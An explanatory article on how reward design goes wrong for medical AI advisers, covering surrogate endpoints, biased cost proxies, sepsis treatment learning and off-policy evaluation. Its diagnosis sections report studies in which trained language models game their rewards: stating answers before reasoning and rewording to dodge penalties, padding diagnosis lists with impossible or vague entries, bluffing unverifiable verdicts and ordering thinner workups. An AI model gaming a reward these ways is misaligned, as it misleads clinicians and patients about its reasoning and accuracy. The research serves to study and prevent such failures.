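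Adding more short-term measurements to the reward would probably not have helped. Fainting, heart failure and nonfatal repeat heart attacks were about equally common in both groups, and nobody could explain how the drugs were killing people.

Ordinary medical records could have made the drugs look good. In CAST and its follow-up trial, patients whose extra beats were easy to suppress had about a 40% lower rate of fatal arrhythmia or cardiac arrest than patients whose beats were hard to suppress. The easily suppressed group had healthier hearts to begin with, which explained part of the difference. Records without a placebo group would show that patients did well when the drugs suppressed their extra beats, and an adviser trained on those records could learn to prescribe the drugs.

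### Lowering blood sugar

People with type 2 diabetes have more heart attacks and strokes when their blood sugar is high. Doctors track blood sugar with HbA1c, the share of haemoglobin that has sugar attached, which reflects average blood sugar over the previous two or three months. The ACCORD trial tested whether lowering HbA1c to normal would protect patients at high risk of heart disease.

*Effects of intensive glucose lowering in type 2 diabetes* (2008) reports a trial in which researchers randomly assigned 10,251 patients, with a median HbA1c of 8.1%, to one of two HbA1c targets. The intensive group aimed for less than 6.0% and reached 6.4% within a year. The standard group aimed for 7.0% to 7.9% and reached 7.5%. After an average of 3.5 years, 257 patients in the intensive group had died, compared with 203 in the standard group, and the researchers ended the intensive treatment early.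 The death rate was an estimated 22% higher in the intensive group (95% confidence interval 1% to 46%). The trial's main outcome, which combined non-fatal heart attacks, non-fatal strokes and deaths from cardiovascular causes, was slightly less common in the intensive group, but the difference could have been due to chance.

*Epidemiologic relationships between A1C and all-cause mortality* (2010), a later analysis of the trial's patients, found that those with higher average HbA1c during treatment were more likely to die. The extra risk from the intensive strategy appeared only in patients whose average stayed above 7%. An analyst who had only the readings and the deaths would have concluded that lower HbA1c was safer and missed that the intensive strategy for lowering it increased deaths.

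ACCORD is weaker evidence than CAST, because its confidence interval only just excludes no effect and similar trials did not clearly repeat the result. *Glucose control and cardiovascular outcomes* compares it with two of them, ADVANCE and VADT:

| | ACCORD | ADVANCE | VADT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patients | 10,251 | 11,140 | 1,791 |
| Median HbA1c at entry | 8.1% | 7.2% | 9.5% |
| HbA1c reached, intensive and standard | 6.4% and 7.5% | 6.4% and 7.0% | 6.9% and 8.4% |
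| Change in deaths with intensive treatment | 22% more | 7% fewer (not significant) | 6.5% more (not significant) |
| Severe low blood sugar, intensive and standard | 16.2% and 5.1% | 2.7% and 1.0% | 21.1% and 9.9% |

The intensive groups in ACCORD and ADVANCE reached the same HbA1c, so a reward based on that number would score them equally. Yet severe low blood sugar was six times as common in ACCORD's intensive group as in ADVANCE's, and only ACCORD had a clear rise in deaths. The patients differed too, so the comparison cannot prove that the method of treatment caused these differences. A commentary on MDedge, a medical news site, says that neither low blood sugar nor any particular drug clearly explained the deaths. It still advises doctors to lower blood sugar as far as they safely can, but a reward for HbA1c alone would not account for safety.

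### Bills and diagnoses in place of health

Blood sugar at least describes the patient's body, whereas many numbers in a hospital database describe what the health system did and depend on who received care.

Large US health systems use commercial programs to choose patients with complex needs for extra help. By industry estimates, such programs cover about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used one that predicted each patient's future healthcare costs. Cost understated Black patients' needs. They had less access to care, so the health system spent less on them than on equally sick white patients. Cost can seem a reasonable stand-in for need because sick people use more care and every insurer already records what it spends.

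The program therefore gave Black patients lower scores than their health warranted. At the 97th percentile of its risk score, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients averaged 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The program predicted cost well, so the usual test of comparing predictions with recorded results would not have exposed the problem, and predicting cost more accurately would not have fixed it. The manufacturer confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients, then worked with the researchers on having the program predict a combination of cost and the number of active chronic conditions instead. Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* reports that this change removed more than 80%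 of the bias on one measure.

This program only predicted costs. An adviser trained to reduce costs would be more dangerous because it could increase its reward by recommending less care.

Counting chronic conditions measures health better than counting dollars, but a condition enters the record only if the patient sees a doctor, the doctor looks for it and someone writes it down. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2017), in *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?*, warn that health data measures both model inputs and outcomes imperfectly, and that models can reproduce and even magnify the errors. Suppose two groups of 1,000 people each include 100 with a disease, and doctors find 80 of the cases in one group and 40 in the other. A model that fits the records perfectly will estimate the risk at 8% and 4%, although the true risk is 10% in both. If doctors then use these estimates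 to decide whom to test, they will miss even more cases in the second group.

### Rewarding the means as if it were the end

Designers sometimes reward a marker knowing that it is only a step towards health, on the theory that rewarding progress helps an adviser learn faster. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show how badly this can go. They distinguish the reward of a state, $r$, which is how good it is in itself, from its value, $V_*$, which measures the future reward to expect from there if every later decision is the best possible. A painful course of treatment has low reward and high value. A proxy $\hat r$ conflates the two if, after rescaling by constants $c>0$ and $k$,

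$$c\,\hat r+k=(1-\beta)\,r+\beta V_*$$

for some $\beta$ above zero and up to 1. A small $\beta$ means that the proxy gives only slight credit for being on the way to something good.

Their three-state example translates easily into a medical setting. An adviser treats one patient at a time. Side effects from a week of treatment subtract 1 point, and the cure that can follow the next week adds 100. After a cure, the adviser waits an average of 100 weeks for the next patient. Curing everyone promptly earns 99 points every 102 weeks, or 0.97 a week.

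If the designer instead rewards good biomarker readings during treatment, each week of treatment scores 5 rather than −1. Curing patients promptly then earns 105 points every 102 weeks, or about 1 a week, while keeping the first patient in treatment forever, with excellent readings, earns 5 a week. Training will therefore favour endless treatment, which scores −1 a week under the true reward, the worst result any policy can produce.

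Marklund and colleagues proved that in their three-state example any fixed degree of conflation, however slight, leads to this worst result if the final reward is large enough and the wait after it is long enough. In the medical version, curing patients would earn more even under the flawed reward if new patients arrived within 19 weeks on average. A busy clinic might therefore avoid this failure, but a health app that earns reward from a single user would still be at risk.

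The theorem covers only that small example, but the researchers expect trouble wherever the best states are hard to revisit and a merely promising state is easy to stay in. This happened in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player must cross a ladder to reach a key. An agent trained on a reward learned from human judgements climbed to the top rung and stayed there. The researchers also give a hypothetical medical case, an AI therapist for obsessive compulsive disorder. Human therapists ask patients to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer and longer. If the AI is rewarded for each short success, and a cured patient stops coming, it may keep setting one-minute exercises. The argument fits chronic diseases such as diabetes less well, since there is no cure to delay and keeping the marker in range is much of what the patient wants.

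Learning the reward from experts does not avoid the problem, because experts also judge a step by where it leads. In the lecture notes *Reward Learning*, Van Roy (2025) gives the example of a robot looking for treasure. People prefer to see it move towards the treasure, so a standard learning method can wrongly assign reward to the squares along the way.

In 1999, Andrew Ng and colleagues published a safe way to reward progress. The designer keeps the true reward and adds a bonus for each improvement and an equal penalty for each deterioration. In the medical example, the adviser would receive the bonus once, when the readings became good, and no further bonus for keeping them good. The bonuses and penalties cancel out over time, so they speed up learning without changing which policy is best.

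### Rewarding a lower predicted risk of death

Research on sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, has used a reward that looks similar. Some projects train on survival itself, but Peng, Ding and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Sepsis Treatment Strategies by Combining Deep and Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning*, wanted a signal after every decision. They had records of 15,415 intensive-care patients, divided into four-hour periods. First they trained a neural network to predict the probability of death, $f(o)$, from the patient's current observations $o$. They then rewarded their adviser for reducing the log-odds of that prediction between one period and the next:

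$$r=\log\frac{f(o)}{1-f(o)}-\log\frac{f(o')}{1-f(o')}$$

where $o'$ is the next set of observations. Over a whole stay, each period's final risk cancels against the next period's starting risk. Apart from a small discount on later rewards, the total is just the first log-odds minus the last. The adviser therefore cannot build up reward by letting a patient get worse and better again, which is the advantage of paying for changes.

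Ng's method adds such a bonus to the true reward, but Peng and colleagues trained on the bonus alone. Their total reward leaves out death, so it is still positive if a patient's last readings look better than the first and the patient then dies.

Using log-odds also affects how much weight the adviser's training gives to each patient's risk. Peng and colleagues used log-odds because the predicted probabilities varied over a small range. Under this formula, cutting a patient's predicted risk of death from 20% to 10% earns a reward of 0.81, and cutting it from 2% to 1% earns 0.70. The rewards are nearly equal, even though, if the predictions are right, the first change saves ten lives per hundred patients and the second saves one.

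Any error in the predictor becomes an error in the reward. This predictor was right 73.1% of the time on test data. More importantly, it learned which readings went with survival under the treatments doctors chose, and the adviser is meant to choose differently. To be a safe surrogate, the predicted risk would have to meet Prentice's condition for everything the adviser might do. Five dose levels for fluids and five for vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) allow about 244 million possible treatment sequences in a day.

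One version of the adviser recommended the maximum dose of both treatments 3.8 times as often as doctors gave it. Peng and colleagues suspected flaws in the neural network that chose the doses, so the reward may not have been the cause. Their final version excluded any dose that doctors had rarely given to similar patients, and its estimated total reward was as high as 5.72, compared with 3.76 for the doctors. But that estimate used the same predicted risk as the training, so it would miss the same problems. The team says it could not reliably evaluate the policies' effect on deaths.

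In *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis*, Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021) kept survival in the reward. Their adviser received 1 if the patient left hospital alive and −1 if the patient died, plus a bonus for any fall in predicted risk along the way. The risk predictor was fairly good. In 85% of pairs made up of one patient who died and one who lived, it assigned the higher risk to the patient who died. Adding the bonus reduced the average recommended fluid from 485 to 419 millilitres per four hours and brought the advice a little closer to what doctors did. The team thinks the reduction may be sensible, since much of it was for patients who no longer had sepsis. But a bonus that followed Ng's method exactly would not have changed the best policy, so this one probably changed the objective as well as the speed of learning.

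The most important input to Liu and colleagues' predictor was the Glasgow coma scale, which measures how alert a patient is. Their adviser controlled only fluids and vasopressors, but a later version that also controlled sedatives could lower the predicted risk by waking patients up, even if their infection had not improved.

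## How models game a reward for correct diagnosis

When a verifier rewards an adviser for naming the right disease, it checks only a small part of what the adviser writes, and training can change the rest. This reward still seems safer than one for a marker such as blood sugar, because the correct diagnosis is already recorded. Even if the record is sometimes wrong, an adviser can't raise its score by changing a patient's readings.

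During training, the model receives a case, writes out its reasoning and gives a diagnosis. A verifier assesses the response and assigns a reward, which is used to update the model. The model can gain reward by neglecting whatever the verifier does not check, or by writing something the verifier wrongly accepts.

### Answers before reasons

In *Med-RLVR*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran this loop on 10,178 multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. They started with a small language model of 3 billion parameters and gave it no examples of medical reasoning to copy. The model had to put its reasoning and the letter of its answer in separate pairs of tags. It earned −1 for breaking the format, 0 for a wrong answer and 1 for a correct one.

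The model learned the format and then learned to reason more briefly. After that, it began to open its reasoning with a sentence such as "The correct answer is C" and explain the choice afterwards. A language model writes one word at a time, and each word depends on the words before it, so reasoning can affect the answer only if it comes first. The reward was the same whether the reasoning came before or after the answer. Later in training, the model worked through the options step by step, but it did this before the opening tag and put only the answer in the space meant for reasoning. By the end, it was reasoning in the right place again, though it still stated some answers early.

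When the team penalised early answers, the model found other ways of wording them. A model with 7 billion parameters showed similar patterns. The same training also taught this smaller model something useful. On health questions from a different test, it scored about 8 percentage points higher than a model trained to imitate the correct answers, so the training would have looked successful to anyone who checked only accuracy.

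Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, tried to stop both tricks by subtracting two penalties from the reward for the answer:

$$R = R_{\text{answer}} - 0.5\,P_{\text{early}} - 0.3\,P_{\text{format}}$$

A program computes $P_{\text{early}}$ by measuring how close the reasoning is in meaning to stock phrases such as "the correct answer is". If the similarity score passes a threshold, it becomes the penalty, which is at most 1. $P_{\text{format}}$ is a fixed penalty for writing too many words before the reasoning. A correct response that reveals its answer early still receives at least 0.5 if its format is otherwise correct, while a carefully reasoned wrong answer receives 0.

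They trained two small models on 1,000 exam questions and tested them on 200 more, plus 200 health questions from another source:

| | Rule-breaking, exam questions | Accuracy, exam questions | Rule-breaking, other questions | Accuracy, other questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen without penalties | 23% | 34% | 45% | 19% |
| Qwen with penalties | 5% | 40% | 20% | 19% |
| Llama without penalties | 11% | 41% | 32% | 20% |
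| Llama with penalties | 6% | 42% | 36% | 15% |

The penalties worked for Qwen, but on unfamiliar questions Llama broke the rules slightly more often and got fewer answers right. The samples were small, so some of these differences could be chance. More seriously, the researchers measured rule-breaking with the same phrase-matching they used to set the penalty, so they would miss a model that learned to reveal its answer in new words, as Zhang and colleagues' model did.

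### Longer lists and vaguer names

Doctors facing an unclear case usually write a list of candidate diagnoses. A model that answers with a list has more room to game the reward than one that picks a single letter on an exam question. Hua and colleagues, whose adviser diagnoses disease from tissue samples, report that models added rare diseases to the list in every case to increase the chance of a match. Some of the diagnoses were impossible for the patient's sex. Models also used categories so broad that they matched many diseases, and the verifier, itself a language model, tended to accept them.

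Padding pays whenever the reward is 1 for a hit anywhere in the list and 0 otherwise. If $p(d)$ is the probability that $d$ is the recorded diagnosis, and the diagnoses on the list $D$ do not overlap, the average reward is

$$E[R]=\sum_{d\in D}p(d)$$

No term is negative, so adding even a far-fetched diagnosis never lowers the reward. Replacing a specific diagnosis with a vaguer one never lowers it either, because "tumour" covers every case that "Kaposi sarcoma" covers and many others.

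When Hua and colleagues trained a model on this hit-or-miss reward, its lists averaged 9.56 diagnoses out of a maximum of ten. On new cases, its lists included the right disease 62.4% of the time, compared with 64.8% for the team's main version, whose lists averaged 7.39 diagnoses.

The main version used the rank-sensitive reward, which falls as the right diagnosis moves down the list or the list gets longer. For a right diagnosis in first place, the formula simplifies to

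$$R=\frac{1-q}{1-q^{\,n}},\qquad q=e^{-1/\tau}$$

where $n$ is the length of the list. Before any test results arrive, the team sets $\tau$ to 0.8, which makes $q$ about 0.29. A correct first diagnosis then earns 1.00 in a list of one and about 0.73 in a list of three. In a list of ten it still earns 0.71, so once a list has three names on it, seven more cost almost nothing.

The formula also has an odd optimum. Averaged over what the disease might turn out to be, the reward for a list is a weighted average of the probabilities of its entries:

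$$E[R]=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i\,q^{\,i}}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} q^{\,i}}$$

An average cannot exceed its largest entry, so no list can score higher than the single most likely diagnosis. Suppose a patient has a 40% chance of disease A and a 35% chance of disease B. Naming only A earns an average reward of 0.40, and naming both earns 0.39, although any doctor would want to see both. The separate bonus of 0.1 for requesting tests that distinguish between the candidates probably makes naming both the better choice again, since a list with one disease has no candidates to distinguish. Judging by the length of its lists, the trained model was still far from this optimum.

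A different formula works better for the same patient. Zhan, Jiao and colleagues (2026) used it in *TrustMed-RL* to train an adviser on published cases of rare disease. If a case has one recorded disease and the model names $n$ diseases, including the right one, the basic score is $1/(0.3n+0.7)$. Naming A alone still earns 0.40 on average, but naming A and B earns 0.58. Adding a third disease with a 2% chance lowers the average to 0.48. The formula therefore rewards naming a plausible second disease but discourages adding unlikely ones.

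A formula based on the length of the list cannot detect vagueness, because a vague diagnosis is still only one entry, so Hua and colleagues use the verifier instead. It receives the diagnoses that the doctors in the original case considered and ruled out, and a candidate that matches most of them counts as too vague. The verifier also checks for contradictions, such as testicular cancer on the list for a patient with ovarian cancer, and for diseases that do not exist. Any of these faults lowers the reward by 0.3 and makes the whole list count as a miss.

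The team never trained a model without this penalty, so its effect is unknown. Only 384 of the 959 training cases came with a list of alternatives for the vagueness check. The quality of the verifier also matters. A smaller one would have nearly halved the cost of judging, but the team abandoned it because it miscounted and misjudged so badly.

Some indirect evidence suggests that the model's hits were mostly real. Three language models that were not used in training judged the final results. A human expert also judged 50 cases and found the right disease on the trained model's list in 68% of them, close to the language models' figure for the full test set.

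The trained model still gave some vague diagnoses, though. In one of the team's examples, a 96-year-old woman with a growth on her eyelid, it listed ten candidates, eight of which began with "metastatic". These included plain "metastatic tumor" and "metastatic lipoma", although lipomas are benign and do not spread. The list did not include the correct diagnosis, Kaposi sarcoma.

The model then requested "molecular testing" without specifying what to test for. The simulator, which has access to the true diagnosis, replied that the sample was positive for HHV-8, the virus that causes Kaposi sarcoma, and the model named the disease. A real laboratory would have needed a specific target to test for. A model trained live against such a simulator could learn to rely on vague requests to get the diagnosis.

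### A lethal headache

Even when diagnoses are scored correctly, a reward for accuracy counts every mistake equally. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 patients with a headache have something lethal, such as a bleed in the brain, and the rest have migraine. An adviser that always answers "migraine" is right 98% of the time but misses all 20. A more careful adviser catches all 20 but raises a false alarm for 50 of the others, so it is right 95% of the time and earns a lower reward.

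If missing a lethal disease is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, an adviser should raise the alarm whenever the chance of the disease exceeds 1 in 101 (about 1%). But under a plain accuracy reward, the adviser gains from naming the lethal disease only when it is more likely than migraine. Asking for a list of diagnoses does not necessarily help, because with the rank-sensitive reward at $\tau=0.8$, adding the lethal disease in second place would lower the average reward from 0.98 to 0.77.

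Accuracy also doesn't measure what the adviser does with a correct diagnosis. *Evolving Interactive Diagnostic Agents in a Virtual Clinical Environment* (Qiu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes an adviser trained in a simulated hospital and tested against scoring guides written by doctors. In one case, a woman had a ruptured ectopic pregnancy and unstable circulation. The adviser ordered the right tests and quickly found the cause, but it did not call for emergency resuscitation or alert the surgical team, the guide's two most heavily weighted actions. The researchers regard treatment as outside the adviser's job. Still, on patients from the hospital data it had trained on, the adviser named the right disease about 63% of the time but earned only about 33% of the weighted points.

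### Guessing and "I don't know"

A reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for everything else also discourages an adviser from admitting ignorance. If the adviser's best guess has a probability $p$ of being right, guessing earns an average reward of $p$ and "I don't know" earns 0, so guessing has the higher average reward even when $p$ is 1%.

Charging a cost $c$ for each wrong answer changes this. A guess then earns $p-c(1-p)$ on average, which is above zero only if

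$$p>\frac{c}{1+c}$$

The adviser should answer when it is more than 50% sure if $c=1$, 80% sure if $c=4$, and 95% sure if $c=19$. If the designer also gives a reward of $a$ for "I don't know", the threshold rises to $(a+c)/(1+c)$. A single value of $c$ cannot suit every disease, because a wrong diagnosis of migraine can do far more harm than a wrong diagnosis of sinusitis.

Penalising wrong answers works only if the adviser can abstain. Zhang and colleagues tried it on exam questions that the model had to answer. The penalty didn't change the model's best choice on any question, so it could not make the model more cautious. Accuracy fell slightly, and the model more often revealed its answer early.

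Choosing the reward amounts is harder than the formula suggests, because a model's behaviour changes as it trains. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) studied rewards of $b$ for a verdict nobody can check and $r$ for a claim with valid evidence. Their clearest example is a model that reviews programs. It can answer "buggy" and supply an input that makes the program fail, which a test can confirm. It can also answer "correct", which no test can prove. If the model is rewarded for "correct" whenever testing finds no fault, it can bluff. In medicine, "nothing serious" would be a similar verdict, since a patient's records may never contradict it.

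Let $p$ be the share of the model's attempts at evidence that pass the check before reinforcement learning begins. An attempt earns $pr$ on average and a bluff earns $b$, so a simple comparison predicts that training will keep the model honest if

$$\frac{pr}{b}>1$$

Rewards for "I don't know" fit the same rule. Here the abstention is the verdict that goes unchecked, and the danger is that the model stops trying. Bottman and Oblomkov used a model that was right on about 70% of the school mathematics problems it attempted. If a right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0, the rule predicts that a reward above about 0.70 for "I don't know" will teach this model to give up even on problems it could solve.

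The researchers tested the rule in seven settings that covered logic puzzles, program review and school mathematics, but not medicine. No run with a ratio above 1 ended in collapse, defined as giving the honest verdict in at most 20% of the cases that call for it. Some runs slightly below 1 also avoided collapse, because the model got better at producing evidence before bluffing became dominant. At a ratio of 0.95 on one set of puzzles, honesty fell in all four runs and then recovered to between 68% and 85%. All four comparison runs collapsed when honest verdicts were rewarded at random, at the starting model's success rate, so that improvement did not increase the reward.

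Training runs just above the threshold first moved towards bluffing and then recovered. In program review, honesty fell almost to zero before recovering, so a designer watching the early results might stop a run that was about to succeed. Raising the reward for evidence much further caused the opposite error. At a ratio of 3, two models that reviewed programs accepted only 45% and 52% of the correct ones. A medical adviser with too large a bonus for finding disease might likewise report disease in healthy patients.

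Before reinforcement learning, the researchers fitted a simple statistical readout to the model's internal activity on one set of puzzles. The readout could still recover the right answer after honesty collapsed, so the bluffing models had not simply lost the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

### Right diagnosis, thin workup

A diagnosis is easier to trust if the adviser ordered the tests that support it. The most direct evidence on whether outcome rewards weaken this link comes from Qiu and colleagues. They built a simulator from the hospital records of more than 114,000 patients. The adviser asks for one test at a time, the simulator writes a result, and the adviser decides whether to continue or give a diagnosis. The researchers trained three models in two ways, one with a reward for the diagnosis alone and one with an added reward for ordering the tests in the patient's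 real workup:

| | Share of real workup ordered: before, diagnosis reward, both rewards | Diagnoses correct: before, diagnosis reward, both rewards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47%, 34%, 47% | 36%, 60%, 61% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 48%, 37%, 43% | 32%, 53%, 53% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48%, 38%, 52% | 35%, 58%, 63% |

"Before" refers to the models after a short round of imitation training that taught them the format. Rewarding only the diagnosis raised accuracy by more than 20 percentage points in every model, but the share of the real workup the models ordered fell by more than 10 points. Adding the reward for tests reversed most or all of that fall without reducing accuracy. Accuracy rose slightly further, though this could be due to chance.

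The fall in testing does not necessarily harm patients, because hospital doctors order some tests that turn out to be unnecessary. With the diagnosis reward alone, the tests the models ordered were also slightly more likely to match the doctors' choices. The diagnosis reward may not be the only cause of the fall. The full reward includes a term for finishing in fewer turns, and if the diagnosis-only runs had it too, it would explain some of the missing tests.

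The simulator may also make diagnosis too easy, because it is given the patient's final diagnosis when it generates each test result. Three doctors reviewed 100 simulated workups, and a majority of them found 95 medically coherent, but a coherent result can still point to the disease more plainly than a real one would. An adviser trained on such results might learn to order fewer tests than real patients need.

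Zhan and colleagues build the workup into the reward for the diagnosis itself. Let $d$ be the credit for a correct diagnosis, from 0 to 1, and $c$ the share of the available imaging and similar records for which the adviser has obtained a specialist's report. In cases with such records, the reward is

$$R=d\,(0.10+0.90\sqrt{c}\,)$$

A fully correct diagnosis earns a reward of 0.10 with no reports, 0.55 with a quarter of the reports, and 1 with all of them. Reports earn nothing if the diagnosis is wrong, so the adviser cannot earn reward by ordering tests and then ignoring the question.

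After reinforcement learning with this reward, the adviser's accuracy on 2,500 cases rose from 24.7% to 37.1%, and the average share of test findings it obtained rose from 57% to 73%. The share of its correct diagnoses made with less than half of the available findings fell from 24% to 12%. For GPT-4o, an older general-purpose model from OpenAI, that share was 32%. Two senior doctors reviewed 200 of the trained adviser's correct cases and rated 83% of them 4 or 5 out of 5 for how well the evidence supported the diagnosis.

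These results show that accuracy and fuller workups can rise together, but not that the evidence term was responsible, since the study does not report a version trained on the diagnosis alone. The reward also has no penalty for ordering tests. The adviser went from about 10 workup steps per case to about 18, out of a maximum of 20. In a hospital, that extra testing would cost money and take time, and some of it would expose patients to radiation or biopsies.

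A model can learn to do better workups without a reward. *MedAction* trained an 8-billion-parameter model by imitation. The team had stronger models work through 2,896 published cases, then removed stretches where the leading diagnosis moved further from the truth or where the tests had little to do with the change in diagnosis. The small model learned to copy the rest. On an outside benchmark, the share of reference tests it ordered rose from 36% to 58%, and its accuracy rose from 51% to 74%. The recorded diagnosis still shaped the training, because the team used it to decide which stretches to keep.

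### Clues in the image

Medical image classifiers learned shortcuts like these before language models did. The best-known example involves collapsed lungs, which doctors often treat by putting a drain into the chest. The drain is visible on later X-rays. Suppose that 80 of 100 X-rays labelled "collapsed lung" show a drain and no other X-rays do. A classifier that looks only for drains will find 80% of the labelled cases, all in patients who are already being treated, and miss the 20 patients whose doctors may not yet know they have a collapsed lung.

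Reinforcement learning alone does not make a model look at images more carefully. In a test, Zhan and colleagues sometimes replaced the image their adviser had ordered with one of the wrong body part or the wrong type, such as an ultrasound scan instead of an X-ray. The safe response is to notice the mismatch and refer the case to a doctor. Before reinforcement learning, the adviser caught 73% of the wrong body parts and 92% of the wrong image types. Afterwards it caught 53% and 82%, although the training included a reward for catching them. Part of the drop may be because the trained adviser ordered different images and so met different mismatches. It also raised false alarms about 2.2% of genuine images, down from 3.9%, so it may have become more reluctant to question any image.

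## Learning treatment from records of who survived

A reward for survival is harder to game than one for diagnosis. But nobody can let an untrained adviser experiment on intensive care patients, so it has to learn from records of what doctors did, and those records leave out many of the doctors' reasons.

The 2018 AI Clinician recommends doses of two treatments for sepsis, intravenous fluids and vasopressors. Doctors disagree about how much of each a patient needs, so a system that learned the answer from past cases could save many lives.

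### How the AI Clinician learned

The developers trained the system on 80% of the records of 17,083 intensive-care admissions at a Boston teaching hospital. They divided up to 72 hours of each stay into four-hour periods and described each period with 48 variables, including age, blood pressure and laboratory results. A clustering program then sorted periods with similar readings into 750 groups, called states. Five levels of fluid and five of vasopressor gave 25 possible dose combinations.

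Next, the developers counted what followed each dose in each state. If 50 patients in one state received a certain dose, and 30 of them were in a second state four hours later, the estimated chance of that move is 60%. Together, these estimates form a simple simulator of intensive care. The only reward comes at the end of a simulated stay and is +100 if the patient survives to 90 days or −100 if the patient dies.

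A method called policy iteration then looks for the best dose in each state. It starts with a random policy and works out the value $V(s)$ of each state $s$, which is the average final reward of patients who pass through it. The value of giving dose $a$ in that state is

$$Q(s,a)=\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,\bigl[R(s')+\gamma V(s')\bigr]$$

Here $T$ is the estimated chance of moving to state $s'$. The reward $R$ is 100 or −100 if the stay ends there and zero otherwise, and $\gamma = 0.99$ slightly discounts later outcomes. If one dose gives a patient a 90% chance of reaching a stable state worth 80 and a 10% chance of reaching a failing state worth −20, its value is 0.99 × (72 − 2), or about 69. A dose with a 70% chance of the stable state and a 30% chance of the failing one is worth about 50. The algorithm switches to the better dose, recalculates the value of every state, and repeats until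 no switch raises any state's value.

The finished policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors gave. The developers tested it on a second database of 79,073 admissions at 128 hospitals. Patients there received vasopressors 17% of the time, while the AI Clinician recommended them 30% of the time.

### One reward for fourteen decisions

The average stay in the Boston records lasted about 14 periods, according to the developers' later account, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019). The reward comes only at the end of the stay, so it does not show which doses helped. Researchers call working this out credit assignment.

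More data helps, but slowly. If the better of two doses in a single period cuts the risk of death from 20% to 18%, an analyst would need about 3,100 patients on each dose for the difference to be twice its standard error. The Boston training records average about ten periods for each pairing of a state and a dose.

The simulator eases this problem by judging a dose mainly on the patient's state four hours later. Everyone who passes through a state helps to estimate its value, so a dose can be credited for moving patients to a state from which most people recover. Some other sepsis projects add intermediate rewards for the same purpose, but these carry the dangers of any surrogate endpoint. The AI Clinician avoids those dangers but makes the strong assumption that a patient's state contains everything that matters for what happens next. With only 750 states, patients who differ in important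 ways often share one.

### Sicker patients get more treatment

Doctors give more treatment to patients who look worse, which can make a good treatment look harmful. In the invented example below, 200 patients are in the same recorded state, and a drug lowers everyone's risk of death by 10 percentage points. Doctors can see which patients are sicker, but the adviser cannot.

| | Given the drug | Deaths with the drug | Not given the drug | Deaths without the drug |
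| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sicker patients | 80 | 32 (40%) | 20 | 10 (50%) |
| Less sick patients | 20 | 1 (5%) | 80 | 12 (15%) |
| All patients | 100 | 33 (33%) | 100 | 22 (22%) |

Within each group the drug saves lives, but across the whole state the average reward is 34 for patients on the drug and 56 for the others. Because of this confounding by severity, training would teach the adviser to withhold the drug. More records of the same kind would make the estimates more precise without correcting the error.

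An adviser could avoid the error if the records held everything that influenced the doctors. The 2026 review *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* says that reinforcement learning from past treatment assumes this, and that the assumption is rarely true. It gives a clinician's overall impression of the patient as an example of what the records leave out.

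The bias appears in trained systems as well as in invented tables. Liu and colleagues found that their sepsis adviser had learned a bias against aggressive treatment, which they traced to the link between heavy treatment and death. They then changed the training method to reduce it. An audit in the American Medical Informatics Association's conference programme describes a model that lowered the vasopressor dose as the patient's lactate rose. Rising lactate is a warning sign in sepsis, and guidelines recommend the opposite response. A second model, which corrected for confounding, did not make this mistake.

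The opposite bias is also possible. When doctors judge that further treatment is futile, they may stop vasopressors, and the patient dies soon afterwards. A program without access to that judgement could wrongly attribute the death to stopping the drug. The AI Clinician's developers therefore excluded patients who had received vasopressors, came off them by the end of the recorded period and died within 24 hours. They could do this because the records contain recognisable signs that treatment was withdrawn, but usually no sign of a doctor's hunch that a patient is about to get worse.

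Severity of illness also complicates the most quoted evidence for the AI Clinician. In Imperial College London's *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients* (2018), the senior author Aldo Faisal said that patients had a better chance of survival when their doctor's decision matched the system's. In the test hospitals, mortality was lowest among patients whose doses matched the recommendation, and it rose the further doses were above or below it. But matching is easy when a stable patient needs no vasopressor and gets none, and that patient will probably live. A patient in crisis is more likely to die, and gets large, changing doses that are hard to match. The same pattern could therefore appear even if the recommendations were no better than the doctors' choices.

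### Scoring a policy that nobody followed

The developers also needed to estimate how patients would have done if doctors had followed the AI Clinician throughout. This is off-policy evaluation, and their method was importance sampling. It gives each patient a weight that depends on how well the treatment they received agrees with the new policy:

$$w_i=\prod_{t}\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{doctors}}(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

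The top of the fraction is the probability that the new policy would give the dose that patient $i$ received in period $t$, and the bottom is the probability that doctors would. If $G_i$ is the patient's final reward, the weighted estimate of the policy's score is

$$\hat J=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,G_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Reweighting patient records is a sound way to estimate how a new policy would perform. If doctors gave a dose to a quarter of the patients in some recorded state, and the new policy would give it to all of them, then each patient who received it counts four times, to represent the three who did not as well. For this to work, doctors must sometimes have given each kind of patient the dose the new policy recommends, and the recorded state must account for their reasons for choosing a dose.

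Suppose six of ten patients live and four die. If each survival scores 100 and each death scores −100, the doctors average (600 − 400)/10, or 20. A new policy agrees with the doctors on the six survivors and recommends something else for the four who died. The evaluation gives those four zero weight because the new policy would never have given the doses they received. That leaves only the survivors, so the policy scores 100. The score would be the same whether its advice would have saved those four patients or killed them sooner.

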